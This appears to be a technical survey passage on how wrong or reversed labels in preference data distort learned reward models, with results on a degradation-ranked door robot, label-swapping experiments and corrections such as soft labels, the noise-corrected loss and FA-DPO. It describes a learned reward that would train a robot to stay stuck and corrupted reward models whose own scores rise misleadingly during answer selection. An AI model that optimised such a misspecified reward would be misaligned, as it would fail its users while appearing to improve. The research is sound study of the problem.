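Errors can bias a learned reward even when they affect only a minority of labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts in a consistent direction when they are in certain states. If the shift moves the share preferring one answer from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the data exactly scores that answer 0.12 higher than the other. This difference is tiny for one pair, but if it recurs across a class of prompts, the model gives every answer of that type a small bonus.

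*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes the same contrast geometrically. In a linear model, the weights on an output's features form a vector whose length sets how far apart the scores are and whose direction sets their order. If errors don't depend on the features, and the features are spread evenly in all directions, the errors shorten the vector without changing its direction. But if the errors fall exactly on the pairs that another weight vector would order differently from the true one, the labels on those pairs match the other vector's order, and training moves the learned weights towards it.

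### The stuck robot's learned reward

The robot that pushes a door it should pull shows how this could happen in D-REX. A run can end with the robot stuck at the door, getting through but falling from the walkway, or crossing it.

| Epsilon | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 100% | 78% | 53% | 28% | 4% |
| Fell | 0% | 6% | 25% | 57% | 95% |
| Crossed | 0% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 2% |

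Ranking these five levels by noise puts a stuck run above a crossing in 81% of the pairs that contain one of each. If the reward model sees only how each run ended, the best Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited runs scores a stuck run 1.4 higher than a crossing, and a crossing 2.1 higher than a fall. A policy that pulled the door open and crossed every time would therefore receive less reward than one that never left the door, so reinforcement learning would teach the robot to stay stuck.

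The learned reward goes wrong because the clone can open the door only through a random action, so an open door is a sign of noise. D-REX's own reward adds up scores over states instead of scoring only the ending, but it would probably go wrong in the same way, because a run with little noise spends more of its steps at the door.

Other schedules have far fewer wrong labels, but most don't fix the reward. The second column below repeats the error rates given earlier for pairs in which exactly one run succeeds, and adds the rate for a new schedule that starts at 0.15.

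| Levels | Failed run labelled as better | Stuck run labelled as better than a crossing | Learned score of a stuck run minus a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 | 51% | 81% | +1.4 |
| 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 | 10% | 79% | +0.9 |
| The same, at least 0.3 apart | 0.2% | 64% | +0.1 |
| 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2% | 64% | +0.5 |
| 0.15 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 | 4% | 41% | −0.4 |

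With the 20 noise levels that Brown and colleagues used for their robots, 90% of the labels comparing a success with a failure are right, but the learned reward still favours staying stuck. Nearly all the failures at high noise are falls, which are ranked correctly and are so numerous that the error rate looks low. The model can learn from these labels that crossing is better than falling, but not that crossing is better than standing at the door.

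Requiring a gap of 0.3 between levels removes most of the bias, but it also removes nearly all the pairs that compare a stuck run with a crossing. With five runs per level, a dataset would contain on average fewer than one such pair, so the learned order of the two would depend on chance.

The labels favour crossing over getting stuck only if the lower of the two levels compared has more crossings per stuck run than the higher one. That ratio keeps rising until epsilon reaches about 0.12, well past the success peak at 0.047. Keeping only levels at or above the success peak, as a pilot study might suggest, is therefore not enough to make the labels favour crossing. With levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, stuck runs still win 55% of their comparisons with crossings.

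Starting at 0.15 finally makes crossing the highest-scoring outcome, by 0.4. But a fall scores about 3.2 lower than a crossing, so opening the door raises the expected score only if the policy then crosses at least 87% of the time. A policy that is still exploring might cross less often than that and learn to stay put.

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues ranked recordings of an idle agent below everything else. Ranking recordings of stuck runs last would probably fix the door robot's reward under any of these schedules, as long as someone had noticed that the robot gets stuck. Comparing outcomes before accepting a label, as Crowley and colleagues did with their boats, would also work.

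### Label corruption as a dose response

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how the share of wrong labels affects a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared, randomly swapped the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average score gap between the two answers in a test pair halved at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

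Accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that a model ranks as people did, hardly moved at first. These are the smaller model's results.

| Labels swapped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 17.4 |

This is roughly what the flip-rate formula predicts, since random errors shrink the gaps without changing the order. The larger model's halving point of 32.6% fits less well, because if a model fitted the corrupted labels exactly, every gap would halve at an error rate of 25% or less. One pass over the data may be too little for an exact fit. The 32.6% is also a rough estimate, since Wu read it from a smooth curve through only five error rates.

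The models trained on random errors became less confident but did not learn the opposite order. Confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none at 50% corruption, while confident wrong ones didn't increase.

The reward models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption. Wu's headline comparison, a rise from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50% corruption, mixes two kinds of correlation. By the original measure, the correlation at 50% was 0.15 because the scores had shrunk towards zero, but their rank order followed length more closely than before.

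Wu then used the corrupted models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. More worryingly, every corrupted model's own score for its chosen answer kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only that score would have seen steady progress.

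Accuracy is an even weaker safeguard for degradation ranking. If the same script makes the training and test pairs, both contain the same reversals, and a model that has learned them gets a high score.

### Why reversals fall on close pairs

In a further experiment, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap based on each pair's score gap. Swapping the labels of the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs after the smallest-gap swaps and 23% after the largest-gap swaps, compared with 20% when a random 30% of labels were swapped.

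If this holds generally, it is a problem for degradation ranking, because reversals caused by small perturbations tend to occur in close pairs. A small perturbation changes little. At an epsilon of 0.02, 47% of the door robot's runs take the same 50 actions at the door as a run without noise. The response curve is also nearly flat around its peak. For the door robot, epsilons of 0.04 and 0.055 lie on opposite sides of the peak, and both give a success rate of 21.5%.

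For text, changing a word or digit is more likely to be harmless or helpful than rewriting a paragraph, and it leaves the answer nearly identical to the original. But outputs with similar amounts of degradation are similar only on average. A run that gets stuck and a run that crosses can come from neighbouring noise levels and still be very different.

Wu's result is hard to reconcile with theory. In a linear reward model with normally distributed gaps, swapping the clearest 30% of labels would reverse the learned direction, while swapping the closest 30% would not change it. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the gaps used to pick the pairs, and knowing this would help resolve the discrepancy.

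Other experiments give the theory some support. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than errors spread uniformly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flipped close pairs more often than clear ones and reports that its methods, which adjust the target gap between the two scores, still performed well. But both experiments left some close pairs correctly labelled, whereas Wu swapped every pair in the chosen group, which is more like a reversal. Wu's experiment should therefore be repeated before anyone relies on its finding.

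### Soft labels and the noise-corrected loss

The simplest correction is to stop treating each label as certain. Write L(A, B) for the usual loss when A is the chosen output, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). With an assumed error rate ε (here an error rate, not a noise level), the soft-label loss is

(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) + ε × L(rejected, chosen).

If every label on a pair agrees, a loss with soft labels of 1 − ε and ε is lowest at a finite reward gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 when ε is 0.1. This stops a model from becoming too confident, but it adds to the shrinkage caused by random label errors instead of correcting it. With 20% errors and ε set to 0.2, the errors shrink a true gap of 2 to about 1, and the soft labels shrink it further to 0.56.

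Chowdhury and colleagues change the plus sign to a minus and rescale:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss works because its average over a label that is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε equals the loss on the correct label. The terms for the wrong order cancel. The correction applies to reward models as well as to DPO. In a test where language models wrote positive film reviews and 40% of labels were wrong, models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 out of 1 with the corrected loss, 0.87 with soft labels and 0.78 with neither. With clean labels the score was 0.99.

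The correction needs a known error rate that is below one half and the same for every pair. At one half, the formula divides by zero. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate rate on pairs held out of training. Cross-validation can't reveal a reversal, because the held-out pairs are labeled backward too.

Some algebra shows what goes wrong when the errors aren't uniform. L(chosen, rejected) − L(rejected, chosen) is just minus the score gap, so

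corrected loss = ordinary loss − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The correction adds a constant push towards whichever output the label favours. When errors are random, these pushes add up in the right direction because right labels outnumber wrong ones, but on a reversal they add up in the wrong direction.

The mixture from earlier has 5% errors on the falling stretch, 80% on the reversal and 20% overall. The table shows the score gap that each loss favours for this mixture when ε is 0.2. A positive gap means the better output scores higher.

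| Pairs from | Labels that are right | Ordinary loss | Soft labels | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stretch | 95% | +2.9 | +1.2 | grows without limit |
| Reversal | 20% | −1.4 | −0.8 | falls without limit |

None of the three methods learns the right order from reversed pairs. Soft labels make the reward gap in the wrong direction smaller, while the corrected loss makes it as large as training allows. The corrected loss has a finite best gap only if the share of right labels on each kind of pair is strictly between ε and 1 − ε. Degradation ranking often breaks that condition because its labels for pairs from the same two levels are either all right or all wrong.

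Even when the errors are random, the corrections can bring only modest gains. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 pairs with randomly flipped labels and supplied the true error rate to both corrections. The table gives each model's win rate against one trained by DPO on unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Soft labels | Corrected loss | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
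|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Soft labels did worse than no correction at every rate, possibly because of the double shrinking. The last two methods estimate which individual labels are wrong. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives each pair a weight between 1 (keep the label) and 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight only when the model ranks the pair the other way.

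PLC-DPO's success is harder to explain. At the three error rates, 10%, 20% and 30% of its correction fell on flipped pairs, the same as if it had chosen pairs at random. It also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. Its gain probably comes from something other than finding wrong labels, such as limiting overconfident scores.

There is also a limit to what any such method can find. Luo and colleagues prove that, even with a perfect reward model and only one label per pair, a test of whether that label was flipped is wrong with probability at least

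1 / (1 + e^|gap|),

if a flip is as likely as not beforehand. That is 12% for a gap of 2 and 38% for a gap of 0.5. If reversals do fall on close pairs, they fall where a single label says least about whether it is wrong.

### Tests with structured errors

Most published tests flip labels at random, but a few since late 2025 have used errors that follow a pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a rule to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as answer length, then flipped every pair above 0.8. Every label in that part of the data was therefore wrong, as can happen in a reversal. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model then ranked clean test pairs correctly.

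| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Soft labels | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Corrected loss | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO, which models the flips | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

At 40%, the corrected loss did worse than DPO and slightly worse than guessing. That fits the algebra above, in which the correction pushes harder towards labels that are consistently wrong.

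FA-DPO uses the flip-rate formula with a separate error rate for each pair, estimated from the lengths of the two answers. The flips barely reduced its performance, partly because Xu and colleagues gave it the kind of feature that had helped determine which pairs were flipped. With real data, a developer would have to guess which features influence the flips.

Flipping labels hurt the models' written answers much less than their rankings. With 40% of labels flipped, the DPO model's answers still beat the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 67% for clean labels. Preference training may again have raised a score regardless of the labels. But on a second dataset, where the chosen and rejected answers differed more, the DPO model's win rate fell from 87% to 27%.

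In simulations with errors tied to an irrelevant feature, Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the learned and true weights. It was about 34 degrees with both ordinary DPO and the corrected loss, compared with 9 degrees when no labels were flipped. The correction brought the size of the weights closer to the truth but did not improve their direction. RW-DPO reduced the angle only to 32 degrees. It starts from an ordinary DPO fit, so if errors have already skewed that fit, it treats the correct labels as the suspicious ones.

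Results from simulated robots are similar. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made label errors depend on features of the behaviour. A leading method designed to resist label noise got much worse in some settings, and a method with no such protection beat it in most of them.

FA-DPO's approach would suit degradation ranking well in one respect, because the experimenter already knows the two perturbation levels, which are the most useful features. The error rate could be a function of those levels instead of a single number. But preference data alone can't determine that function, because a reward with every label right and the opposite reward with every label wrong fit the data equally well. Luo and colleagues also describe this symmetry for their weights. Someone has to judge some outputs to tell which reward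 is correct, which is the purpose of the pilot study.

### Wider gaps and ties

Requiring a minimum gap between the perturbation levels in a pair makes random errors rarer and, unlike the corrected loss, doesn't need an estimate of the error rate. However, reversed pairs with one level below the peak can still remain.

Gao and colleagues tried a similar filter that drops pairs on which a reward model has low confidence. The filter helped with some kinds of error, but stronger penalties for moving away from the starting model generally didn't. But if the reward model had learned a reversal, it would have high confidence in the wrong order, and the filter would keep those pairs.

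Allowing ties deals with a different problem, the flat stretches, where the ordinary loss forces the model to find a difference that isn't there. PLC-DPO, which Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, introduced, treats each pair as a mixture of a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. The loss for a tie is

log(1 + e^|gap|),

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. A soft label with ε = ½ has its minimum in the same place but pushes more and more weakly as the gap closes. The tie loss keeps pushing with at least half its full strength until the gap reaches zero.

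Cho and colleagues estimate the mixture from the model's score gaps. A large gap in the label's favour counts as evidence that the label is right, a large gap the other way as evidence of a flip, and a small gap as evidence of a tie. When pairs are reversed, the model may already agree with the backward labels, and the method would then count them as correct.

An experimenter who degrades outputs can often identify ties without a model, for example when a script left the text unchanged or when both of the door robot's runs failed. If the pilot found no meaningful difference between two levels of degradation, the experimenter can treat pairs from those levels as ties or leave them out.

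Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" also record how strong a preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on these labels and found that accuracy held steady when all the labels shifted systematically, but fell from 80% to 76% as random corruption rose from 25% to 50%. The paper describes the systematic shift as a calibration error. Such an error changes how strong a preference looks, so it is milder than a reversal, which changes which output is preferred.
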